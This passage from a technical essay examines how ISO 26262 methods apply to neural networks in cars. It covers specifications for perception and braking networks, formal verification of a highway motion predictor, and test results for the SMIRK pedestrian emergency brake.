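Developers also cannot require local robustness around every possible image. If it held everywhere, the classifier's answer would stay the same along a series of small steps from any image to any other, so it would give every image the same answer. The developers therefore have to choose reference images, and the property covers only small neighbourhoods around them. Geng and colleagues found that the neighbourhoods in which robustness could be proved around all the MNIST training images contained none of the test images. In one of their examples, the training image closest to a test image differed from it by much more than 0.2, yet changing the training image's pixel values by 0.2 was enough to make the network misclassify it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also describes such regions as too restrictive for unseen data.

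Geng and colleagues propose writing the specification in terms of the network's internal units instead. For each digit, they record which ReLU units are on and which are off for nearly all training images of that digit. They then try to prove that the network classifies every input that follows this pattern as that digit. Patterns for which the proof succeeded covered up to 84% of the test images. Stricter patterns let in fewer images of other digits but also cover fewer images of the intended digit. The loosest pattern for zero covered 967 of the 980 test images of a zero and 20 images of other digits, while a stricter one covered 775 images of a zero and 1 image of another digit.

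This is an odd safety requirement, because the pattern comes from the network being verified. If a detector had learned to ignore children, the pattern for "no pedestrian" would include them, and the proof would confirm that classification. Retraining also changes the pattern, so developers would need a new specification for every release.

### How much change a detector must tolerate

Road conditions change images by far more than a small ε. Frost, glare or a lens slightly out of focus alters almost every pixel, yet most people still recognise what they see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard, so a change in an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either.

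They first measured how much change people tolerate. About 2,000 participants saw images for 0.2 seconds each and said whether each one contained a car. The researchers altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and contrast. They chose these alterations using the catalogue of computer-vision hazards that Radlak and colleagues cite, keeping 954 of its 1,470 entries. They measured the visual change Δ on a scale from 0, where people cannot see the change or it improves the picture, to 1, where all information is lost. People's accuracy held up to Δ = 0.84 for frost but only up to 0.48 for colour changes.

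The requirement for frost is then:

accuracy on frosted images with Δ ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A machine can check this requirement, and unlike local robustness it covers changes that matter on a road. But it compares the network only with itself, so a poor network can pass. In the paper's worked example, a classifier that is right on a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones satisfies the requirement. The requirement is also an average, so a network may miss some cars in frost that it detected in the original images, if it detects others that it had missed.

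The statistical test, by contrast, is too strict. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The test adds 1.645 standard deviations to the loss and requires a result of zero or less, so ResNet50 failed with about 1.45 points. A network with no average loss and the same standard deviation would also fail, because passing would require measurably better accuracy on noisy images than on clean ones. A carmaker would want to specify a small allowable loss.

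### A network on speeds and distances

Developers can write much stronger properties when the inputs are physical quantities. Consider a network that receives the car's speed v and the distance d to a stationary obstacle, and returns the braking deceleration. Constant braking at a deceleration a stops a car in a distance of v²/(2a), so the car needs at least v²/(2d). At 15 metres per second and 25 metres, that is 4.5 metres per second squared. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, the developers could require:

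- Range: F(v, d) lies between 0 and 9.
- Monotonicity: F(v, d) never falls when v rises, and never rises when d rises.
- Stopping: if v²/(2d) ≤ 9, then F(v, d) ≥ v²/(2d).

No term needs grounding, since each stands for a number with a unit. The input space is also small. A grid from 0 to 40 metres per second and from 1 to 200 metres, in steps of 0.1, has about 800,000 points, which a computer can check quickly. With a proof of monotonicity, the grid also covers the points in between, because the output anywhere in a grid cell is at least the output at the cell's slowest and most distant corner. For the cell that starts at 15 metres per second and 25 metres, it is enough for the output at that corner to reach 4.56.

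A network that always brakes at 9 m/s² meets all three conditions, even for an obstacle 200 metres away. The developers would therefore add an upper limit, for instance that the output may exceed v²/(2d) by at most 0.5 m/s², which makes the specification nearly complete.

Similar properties exist for electric motors. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) mentions networks that estimate magnetic flux and speed. If a network estimated a motor's temperature, a higher current should never lower the estimate when everything else stays the same. Properties can also come from a trusted conventional algorithm. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives properties for networks in computer systems from reference algorithms, and notes that the quality of expert-written properties is unclear.

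### The rule against learning what a team can program

Under Salay and Czarnecki's rule, developers must program whatever a programmed component can do acceptably. They would therefore not be allowed to train a network to compute the braking formula, which fits in one line of code.

They also suggest ways to shrink the part that needs learning. If one component has to detect both pedestrians and obstacles, the team can split it and program the obstacle detector. The team can also replace a vague requirement with a stricter one that it can specify. For example, a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. This substitution fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person.

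Salay and colleagues had earlier written only that conventional programming "can be required" for functions that developers can specify fully. The stronger 2018 wording is open to at least three objections.

"Obstacle" may be no easier to specify than "pedestrian". The radar in the German engineers' example mistook drink cans and gully covers for cars. A program can report everything that reflects a signal, but someone must then decide which reflections the car should brake for, and a plastic bag and a concrete block may look alike to the sensor. The stricter requirement reduces only the risk of missing objects. If it makes the car brake hard for a bag on a motorway, it creates the ASIL D hazard described in the first section.

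The rule also forbids networks where they are easiest to assure, because a complete specification defines the correct answer for every test and the property that each proof must establish. The braking network could pass an exhaustive check, which no pedestrian detector can. Developers might want such a network to approximate a calculation that is too slow for the car's processor, such as a detailed simulation of tyre forces. Salay and Czarnecki's word "acceptably" could allow this, since a program that takes too long is not acceptable, but they explain the rule only in terms of whether the requirement can be specified.

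A third difficulty is that a team wanting to use a network has an incentive to leave its requirement vague, so that it can report that the function has no complete specification. An assessor would have to ask whether someone could have written a better requirement, which is hard to answer from the documents alone.

The rule seems most defensible as a burden of proof. A team that chooses a network for a function it can specify should have to justify the choice and then verify the network against the whole specification, not just against examples.

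### Requirements for the data

The second half of the pedestrian detector's specification describes the data for training, validation and testing. Salay and Czarnecki ask that the data cover the range of inputs, more densely where an error would do more harm. They take the methods from Part 6's table for deriving test cases, Table 8 in the 2018 edition: analysis of requirements, equivalence classes (groups of inputs that should produce similar behaviour), boundary values and error guessing.

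Suppose the team distinguishes adults from children, two crossing directions, two distances, three kinds of clothing and four kinds of weather. That makes 96 combinations, so requiring 100 images of each would take 9,600 images. Adding day, dusk and night triples the number. If someone has labelled each image with these factors, the team can easily check such a requirement by counting, but the count cannot reveal a factor that nobody thought of.

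The partial specification can help to fill the table. An invariant such as "snow does not change the answer" lets developers add artificial snow to a labelled image and keep the label. Salay and Czarnecki call cases that developers can label automatically this way "known unknowns". For all other missing cases, the "unknown unknowns", they offer only partial remedies, such as a search for rare events or a device that detects unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving. When analysing the uncertainty of the data, the team has to consider sensor noise, which more data will not remove, and gaps in knowledge, which more data may close.

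Giving dangerous cases extra weight in the training data harms the network's calibration. If a tenth of the images show a child stepping out from behind a car, the network learns that this is common, and its confidence values no longer match how often it is right on real roads. A team that requires both dense coverage of dangerous cases and calibration needs a second data set with realistic frequencies.

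The data can also serve as a precondition. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, requires the recognition component to perform satisfactorily under normal conditions and to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake unnecessarily. A component that meets the second requirement stays within the range its data describe, but the developers still have to define "resemble".

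### Requirements that change after failures

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) treats requirements as something to revise during development. It uses a standard relation from requirements engineering, in which the assumptions about the surroundings (D) and the specification (S) must together guarantee the requirement (R). When a test fails, developers can improve the network or its data (S), narrow the conditions under which the car may drive (D), or make the requirement more precise (R).

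They tried this on a simulated car with a network for detecting pedestrians and a programmed brake controller. A search program varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The network, trained on a general collection of photographs, consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. A child in clear weather is a valid test in that setting, so the researchers changed the training. After they added 1,000 images of children, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in clear weather. A further attempt with only 50 images of failures changed almost nothing.

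A larger network detected more pedestrians but braked late at short distances, which the researchers attribute to its longer computing time. A car at 50 km/h moves only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed. The additional images came from a data set made with the same simulator as the tests. Many of the tests also had few runs. In fog, the original experiment had five per type of pedestrian, and a system that fails 40% of its runs would still pass all five about 8% of the time.

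Extreme fog, by contrast, led them to revise the assumptions, which had not stated how far the car must be able to see. That is legitimate only if something keeps the car from driving in such fog. Otherwise the detector can still fail there, even though the documents no longer count it as a failure. An assessor should check changes to D and R most closely, because they take less work than collecting new data and make the same tests pass.

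Other studies make individual requirements more precise. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that a perception capability can be available overall but insufficient in one region around the vehicle, so an average detection rate may hide poor detection at the kerb. A common measure of a detected pedestrian's position is how far the reported box overlaps the true one. This measure can give the same score to a box that is too large and one that cuts off the side of the pedestrian nearest the car. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) instead tie the measure to the safety goal and add a conservative correction after the detector. When they turned their argument for this correction into a formal proof, they found that they had left out some claims.

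Such requirements are also hard to keep up to date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry. Participants described networks whose behaviour changes with each retraining while the documents still describe an older version. New cameras change the resolution and field of view, and one engineering manager said that countries have begun to adapt the tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, to their own needs. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible, and the frost requirement is an example. Hu and colleagues found a limit of 0.84 for one collection of images and 0.61 for another with much lower resolution. A carmaker that changes its camera would therefore have to repeat the experiment with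 people before reusing the requirement.

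## Formal verification at ASIL C and D: the case of a highway motion predictor

Part 6 lists formal verification in Table 4, for the software architecture, and in Table 7, for software units. In the 2018 edition, its recommendation levels are the same in both tables. The two most similar methods, semi-formal verification and static analysis based on abstract interpretation, appear only in Table 7.

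| Method | Table | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | 4 and 7 | o | o | + | + |
| Semi-formal verification | 7 | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | 7 | + | + | + | + |

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* illustrates the difference between the first two rows. It maps the standard to a process for writing code in SPARK, a programming language in which developers attach conditions to their code and a tool tries to prove them. Developers check the conditions while tests run for the semi-formal row and prove them for the formal row.

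ISO 26262 does not require formal verification at ASIL D. Both tables label it 1e, one of several alternatives, so a team has to justify only the combination of methods it chooses. For an ordinary program, the team can usually argue that inspection, static analysis and tests are enough, since all three are rated ++. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, is stricter. Zhang and Li report that it highly recommends formal methods at high integrity levels but does not recommend AI technologies there.

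Omitting formal verification leaves a larger gap in the evidence for a trained network than for conventional code. Ten of the fourteen methods in Table 7 are rated ++ at ASIL D. Four of them (inspection, control flow analysis, data flow analysis and static code analysis) examine the code and miss faults in the weights. The other six mostly run the unit on selected inputs. Only formal verification and abstract interpretation can show how the weights behave for every input in a set, and ISO rates both only +.

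### A proof on the two-unit network

The two-unit network from the first section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2. Suppose its one requirement is that y be at least −0.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1.

The quickest attempt uses the ranges that abstract interpretation gave for the C function, which put h1 between 0 and 2, h2 between 0 and 1, and y between −1 and 2. Since −1 is below −0.5, these ranges don't prove the requirement. They don't refute it either. For y to reach −1, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 is 1, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 0 too.

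A proof becomes possible after splitting the inputs by the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = h1 = x1 + x2.
- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2.

Neither expression can be negative, so y is at least 0 and the requirement holds. The split alone would not have been enough, because in the second case h1 still ranges from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1. The proof also has to keep the formulas for h1 and h2 so that x1 cancels.

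Tools for proving such properties belong to two families. Bound propagation passes limits on the inputs through the network, layer by layer, until it has limits on the output. Ranges are the simplest version. A better one keeps limits that are straight-line functions of the inputs. When a weighted sum s lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) never exceeds (s + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. For the two-unit network this gives:

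y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5 × x1 + 1.5 × x2 − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This equals the required limit, so linear bounds prove the property without a split. They could not prove a limit of −0.4, although the network meets that too. Bound propagation is fast, but its bounds usually get looser with every layer.

Exact solving translates the network into constraints and gives them to a general-purpose solver. One common translation is a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For the second unit it introduces a variable b that is either 0 or 1:

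- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≥ x1 − x2
- h2 ≤ b
- h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − b

The constraints force h2 to be 0 and x1 to be at most x2 when b = 0, and they force h2 to equal x1 − x2 when b = 1. The solver minimizes y. It first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, the same as the linear bounds. Then it tries b = 0 and b = 1 and finds a minimum of 0 each time. If an exact solver finishes, it either proves the property or returns an input that violates it.

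In exact verification, each undecided unit may double the number of cases. Forty undecided units allow about 10¹² cases, and 240 allow about 10⁷². Solvers skip most of these because a good bound can rule out a whole group at once, but nobody can tell in advance how many will remain.

A tool can split the inputs instead of the units. Halving the ranges of x1 and x2 produces four squares, and simple ranges then give a lower limit of −0.5 or higher in each, which is enough here. This works well for networks with a few inputs. With 84 inputs, halving every range once produces about 2 × 10²⁵ boxes.

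### The highway experiment

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria, applied exact solving to a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway (*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2017). The network's 84 inputs describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. Its output is a probability distribution over possible actions, each combining a lateral (sideways) velocity with a longitudinal acceleration.

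Nobody can write down the right action for every traffic situation, so the network has no full specification. But the researchers could state a partial one, which is that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left when a vehicle is to the left of the car. Formally, the mean of the distribution must then stay below a threshold.

They first checked that the training data contained no examples of such risky driving. Then they encoded each network as a mixed-integer linear program and used a solver to find the highest lateral velocity the network could output when there was a vehicle on the left. They ran the solver on a cloud machine with 12 processor cores.

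The first column of the table gives the size of each network, where 4 × 10 presumably means four layers of ten units. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the time to close the gap between two cars side by side at the velocity found. The gap is 1.7 metres, assuming lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide.

| Network | Highest lateral velocity (m/s) | Solving time | Time to contact |
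|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours | 1.0 second |
| 4 × 60 | Not found before the time-out | – | – |
| 4 × 60, only proving a limit of 3 m/s | At most 3 | 3.1 hours | At least 0.6 seconds |

All the networks learned from the same data, yet the highest velocity varies more than fourfold between them. Cheng and colleagues call it surprising that some of them could not guarantee the safety property. The data contained no dangerous examples, so reviewing it would not have revealed that some networks had learned to suggest a sharp move towards an occupied lane. Ordinary tests might also have missed this if the inputs that trigger the suggestion are rare.

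A team could use the variation by training several networks and keeping one that passes the proof. Choosing the one with the best test score would be risky, because it may only have been lucky on that test set. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in the stated set. The team would still have to test how well the chosen network drives, because a network that always suggests going straight ahead would also pass. The paper does not report how accurate the networks were.

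Solving time depends on more than network size. The 4 × 20 network took about 19 times as long as the larger 4 × 25 network, probably because more of its units were undecided. Among the larger networks, adding ten units per layer raised the time from 11 minutes to 3.7 hours, a factor of about 20. If the same factor applied again, the 4 × 60 network would need about three days. That network has roughly 16,000 weights before its output layer, compared with 252,000 in NVIDIA's steering network.

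The last two rows show that developers can save time by proving a fixed velocity limit instead of finding the highest velocity. To find the highest velocity, the solver must locate the worst input and rule out anything worse, but to prove a limit, it can discard a group of cases as soon as their upper bound drops below that limit. A safety requirement already contains a threshold, so developers normally need only the proof.

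The threshold has to come from the safety analysis, but 3 m/s looks like it was chosen because the solver could handle it. A car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a whole lane in 1.2 seconds, much faster than in a normal lane change. The proof for the 4 × 60 network therefore rules out only extreme lateral speeds, and slower ones could still cause a collision. The paper gives no threshold for the other networks. Only the 4 × 20 network would meet a limit of 0.5 m/s.

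How strict the property is also depends on which mean it limits. The network describes its distribution as a mixture of several bell curves. If the property limits the mean of the whole mixture, a distribution that gives 75% probability to staying in the lane and 25% to moving left at 2 m/s could pass, because its mean is 0.5 m/s. Limiting the mean of each bell curve separately would exclude this distribution. It would also limit the mean of the whole mixture, which can't exceed the largest mean among its parts.

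Cheng and colleagues present the experiment as part of a certification proposal that would replace MC/DC with formal analysis against safety properties as evidence that a network is correct. They also suggest two ways to make proofs easier to obtain. Developers could train the network with the known safety rules, so that it is more likely to satisfy them, or use quantized networks, which store numbers in a few bits and allow other kinds of solver.

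### The Adelard objection

Khlaaf and Ryan, two safety engineers at the British consultancy Adelard, doubt that formal methods carry over to learned systems. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York, they argue that traditional formal methods assume engineers can determine what a system does through its design and implementation, and can infer what it does by analysing its source code. Neither assumption holds for a learned system, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and its source code does not contain the learned behaviour.

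Both observations are correct, so proving properties of a network's training or inference code cannot verify the network. A proof that the inference code multiplies and adds correctly holds for every set of weights, good or bad. In the highway experiment, however, the solver received the trained weights rather than the source code. These weights are as explicit as any program and stay fixed in the car, and together with the inference code they determine the output for every input. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that researchers must devise new verification techniques for neural networks, and tools that analyze the weights are such techniques.

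This reply holds only if the network's weights are frozen. Zhang and Li write that static verification is possible for networks that learn only during development, while networks that keep learning in operation need verification at run time.

Salay and Czarnecki's objection, that someone has to understand an implementation to interpret the results of formal verification, applies to only part of the process. Engineers can use the result "at most 0.47 m/s" without knowing what any unit of the highway network stands for. They can also understand a failed proof, because it gives a traffic situation in which the network suggests moving into another car. Repairing the network is harder. An engineer can trace a failing case in ordinary code to a faulty line, but a network has no such line, so the team has to retrain it and try again.

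Khlaaf and Ryan are more sceptical about the properties that researchers choose to prove. Most of the work they reviewed concerns robustness around single inputs. They object that the neighbourhoods around these inputs are arbitrary, that no one can list all the points around which a classifier should be stable, and that it is unclear which safety claim such a result would support. For a camera network, a proof that no tiny change to one photograph alters the output does not obviously help to show that the car will brake for pedestrians. The highway property does support a safety argument, because it limits a movement that the hazard analysis would identify as dangerous.

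Khlaaf and Ryan accept that formal verification is promising for well-specified systems that a team could also have programmed by hand, but they exclude perception from cameras and laser scanners. Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, can check general properties if developers can write them as constraints.

The highway predictor falls between these groups. No one could have written its full specification, but the researchers still had a useful property to prove because the inputs are speeds and distances, not pixels. Khlaaf and Ryan's limit is therefore somewhat too narrow. A proof needs one safety-relevant condition on measurable inputs and outputs, and a network can have such a condition without being well specified as a whole. They are still largely right about perception, since the reference networks of Xie and colleagues only shift the question to a second network.

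### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Its small benchmarks include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, for which tools can prove or disprove properties over large regions of the input space. Typical image benchmarks use classifiers with up to a few million weights and allow every pixel to change by one or two brightness levels out of 255. The largest benchmark up to 2024 was an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but some of its properties allow only a few pixels to change. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, had the best overall score every year from 2021 to 2024. For driving, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) includes the car's continuous motion as well as the network's output in its proofs about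 straight-line driving on a highway, and it characterizes all the unsafe behaviour of two networks trained in a driving simulator. Network size alone does not predict whether a proof will succeed. The largest highway predictor has only 240 units, few by the competition's standards, but its property covers a wide region over 84 inputs, which is much harder to verify than a tiny neighbourhood of one image.

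### What the proof is worth as evidence

A developer who enters a proof under row 1e of Table 7 has to explain how it helps show that the unit meets its requirements. For ordinary code, a proof can replace a lot of other work. Under its process, NVIDIA does not test requirements that the tool has proved or look for coverage gaps in fully proved code. It also exempts fully proved code from its cyclomatic complexity limit of 10. It justifies this by the small remaining risk that proved code breaks its requirements.

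These exemptions depend on the proved requirements being complete, and the highway predictor does not meet that condition. In the SPARK process, reviewers check by hand that the written requirements are correct and complete, so proving them all covers everything the unit should do. The highway property covers only one kind of mistake and does not limit unnecessary braking, moves to the right or failures to leave a blocked lane. A proof can therefore replace tests only for that property, and the rest of the unit needs as much testing as before.

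In its account of the standard, AbsInt, a maker of static analysis tools, similarly recommends that static verification always come first and that tests concentrate on the properties static verification has not covered.

**From the network to the car.** The safety requirement concerns cars, but the proved property covers only the network's inputs and outputs. If the perception software misses the vehicle on the left, the network receives inputs that describe an empty lane, and the proof does not apply. The planner that receives the suggestion may also pick an action far from the mean. The proof is therefore one part of an argument like the lane keeper's. The formal verification in Table 4 suits this argument because it concerns the architecture. A team could use it to prove that the car stays out of an occupied lane if the perception software, the network and the planner each keep to their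 stated limits.

**The input set.** A proof covers only the inputs specified in it. Cheng and colleagues do not give the region that counts as "left" or the ranges of the other inputs, so an assessor would have to ask for both. Suppose the region covers vehicles whose centre is up to 5 metres ahead of or behind the car's own. A vehicle 6 metres behind and 5 m/s faster is outside the region, but it will be alongside in little more than a second. A region that is too large includes combinations that never occur, such as two vehicles in the same place. The solver may then report a violation that could not occur on the road, and the team may retrain the network unnecessarily. Making the region too large is still safer than making it too small, because the proof then covers all the real cases.

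**Exact arithmetic and the deployed code.** The calculations on the two-unit network treat weights and inputs as exact numbers. A processor in a car rounds them. Suppose it uses an eight-bit format that holds the values from −1 to 127/128 in steps of 1/128. The weight −1 fits, but the weight 1 becomes 127/128, or about 0.992. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both units now give 0.992, and the output is:

y = 0.992 × 0.992 − 0.992 ≈ −0.008

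The proof shows that y is never negative in the exact network, but y can be negative in the network in the car. That network still meets the requirement of −0.5 because the proof left a wide margin.

Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) show the same gap in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, where their diagram of current practice separates a network's original implementation from a "verifier friendly" one. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) wants to close the gap by interleaving the proof with the executable code, so that the two cannot diverge.

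Until such methods are mature, developers can allow for the difference. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* defines conformance with a precision parameter, which lets an implementation deviate from its model by a stated amount. In the highway case, if a team with a limit of 0.5 m/s showed that the deployed 4 × 20 network never differs from the exact one by more than 0.01 m/s, the proved maximum would rise from 0.467 to 0.477 m/s and still pass. The back-to-back comparison test in Table 7, which ISO highly recommends at ASIL C and D, can measure the difference on many inputs, but only an analysis of the rounding errors can bound it for all inputs.

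Clause 9.4.5 of the standard addresses the same problem in testing. If a team tests a unit outside its target environment, it must analyse the differences between the two environments, and ISO gives different data word widths as an example. A proof about exact numbers is also far from the target environment, so an assessor could reasonably expect the same analysis.

Faults in the surrounding code can also cause the car to run a different network from the one that was formally verified. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial static analyser on the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Among other problems, they found many places where the program releases memory without checking that it is allowed to. They warn that this could lead to the network loading wrong but plausible weights. The error detecting codes that Annex C recommends for calibration data would catch the wrong weights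 if the program checks the codes after loading.

A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input the verifier gives, but there is no comparable check for a reported proof. A bug that makes the verifier accept a false property would probably go unnoticed, so under Part 8 it seems to need the highest tool confidence level, TCL3, like the program that measures the error rate. AdaCore qualifies its SPARK tools, which NVIDIA's process uses, for ASIL D, but network verifiers are mostly research software. Some can write a certificate for each proof that a much smaller program checks, and that program would be easier to qualify than the verifier.

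Ordinary solvers also use rounded arithmetic, so they typically tolerate constraint violations of about one part in a million. Cheng and colleagues report velocities to five or six digits, and the last digits may not be reliable. This does not matter if the result is well below the limit, but a team should not accept a proof that succeeds by a margin of 0.000001.

With these points settled, the rationale for the 4 × 20 network might read as follows: for every input within the listed ranges that places a vehicle in the listed region on the left, the deployed network outputs a mean velocity to the left of at most 0.48 m/s. No number of tests could support this statement for all inputs, and it is stronger evidence than most ordinary software has for a single requirement. The team has to run the solver again after retraining, and the results for the 4 × 20 and 4 × 25 networks suggest that either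 the maximum velocity or the solving time may change substantially.

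## Unit tests and structural coverage: the case of a pedestrian emergency-braking network

A proof needs a property that a solver can handle. A pedestrian detector has few such properties, so its developers depend mostly on tests. Part 6 lists its methods for unit tests in the last five rows of Table 7 and in Tables 8 and 9.

| Table | Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
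| 7 | Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 7 | Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| 7 | Resource usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ |
| 7 | Back-to-back comparison test | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 8 | Analysis of requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 8 | Equivalence classes | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 8 | Boundary values | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 8 | Error guessing | + | + | + | + |
| 9 | Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
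| 9 | Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 9 | MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Salay and Czarnecki reject only one of the five kinds of test for learned components, the back-to-back test. They accept the other four, but limit requirements-based tests to what a partial specification covers.

### SMIRK and its test data

SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake whose safety case was discussed under data requirements, is open-source software that Swedish researchers and companies built for a driving simulator. They warn against using it in a real car. A radar watches for objects ahead. If the car would hit one within 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a version of the YOLO detector with about 7.5 million weights. If YOLOv5s reports a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks unfamiliar.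 If the detection also passes a few plausibility rules, SMIRK brakes with full force.

SMIRK's intended driving conditions are deliberately very simple. It is designed for country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how the researchers turned these conditions into equivalence classes. The simulator offers eight human figures. For each figure they scripted 616 scenarios:

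- 280 crossings from the left, combining 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 distances
- 280 crossings from the right, with the same combinations
- 28 walks towards the car and 28 away from it, combining 4 speeds and 7 positions across the road

They added 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road, because SMIRK must not brake for these.

They then divided the data by figure. Three figures in casual or business clothes went into training, and two similar ones into the developers' own tests. The researchers reserved a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification, which engineers from a different company carried out. A random split would have put nearly identical frames from the same video in both training and testing, making the results look better than they should.

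### Results against the requirements

The verification data contain 208,884 images. The table compares the results with five of SMIRK's performance requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
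| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% (3% in the evaluation) | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | – |

The limit on false positives is much stricter than the limit on misses because the hazard analysis rated unnecessary braking as nearly impossible for the driver to control. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake.

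The paper concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the fourth row does not support this. The written requirement allows SMIRK to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the evaluation used a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK misses more than once in 2.3% of sequences, which exceeds the written limit. Without the detector, it exceeds the limit on false positives, so neither version meets the written requirements.

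The pass criterion also needs care. In the study, a detection counts as correct if the area shared by the reported and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. Suppose a distant child fills a box 10 pixels wide and 30 high, and the detector reports a box of the same size 4 pixels to the side. The boxes share 180 pixels and together cover 420, a ratio of 0.43, so the detection counts as a false positive even though braking would still be right. Of the 512 false positives for the child figure, 507 occurred beyond 80 metres, where the figure is only a few pixels wide.

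The average over all pedestrians also hides where the misses occur, so the researchers reported separate results for eight slices of the data, such as near, far, running and partly visible pedestrians. Two slices show problems that do not appear in the averages.

The anomaly detector made SMIRK miss the pedestrian in 2,762 more images, all with the pedestrian less than 50 metres away. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these misses, and the miss rate for that figure rose from 0.1% to 3.8%. In the developers' tests, where the figures were dressed much like those in training, the detector had added only 21 misses. It probably rejected the worker because the clothes differed from those in the training data. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so the miss rate per image does not show how many encounters SMIRK would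 fail in.

The detector missed 16% of pedestrians in the 1,031 images where the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the picture. The anomaly detector raised this to 22%, although the limit for all pedestrians within 50 metres is 7%. The edge of the image is a boundary value in the sense of Table 8, and a pedestrian stepping into view from the side passes through it. The researchers recorded this weakness but set no separate limit for these images.

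All these images come from a simulator, where nothing appears unless a script adds it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how to test a detector than of how well this one would perform on a road.

### From 2,430 combinations to 25 tests

To test the whole system, the researchers defined classes for six factors: the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. These classes make 2,430 combinations. The researchers reduced them to 25 with pairwise testing, which selects tests so that every pair of classes from any two factors occurs at least once. For the basic shapes, they reduced 324 combinations to 13.

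The 25 tests cannot cover every pair, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs. For example, no test has the child walking straight towards the car. None of the 13 tests with shapes has an object that stands still or starts on the road, although the researchers list both classes. An assessor can easily find such gaps by comparing the list of classes with the list of tests.

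In all 25 pedestrian tests, SMIRK sent the brake command at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 and 20 metres from the car. In the 20-metre test, the car was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. The car and pedestrian were approaching each other at about 19 m/s, which left roughly a second before impact. Full braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second in that time. The brakes seem to have acted late, which no test of the network alone would reveal. SMIRK never braked for a basic shape.

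### Interface and resource tests

An interface test checks that values pass between units in the agreed form and range. SMIRK's detector takes images of 752 × 480 pixels and returns the position and size of each box relative to the image. Both formats are easy to check, and the method applies to the network without change.

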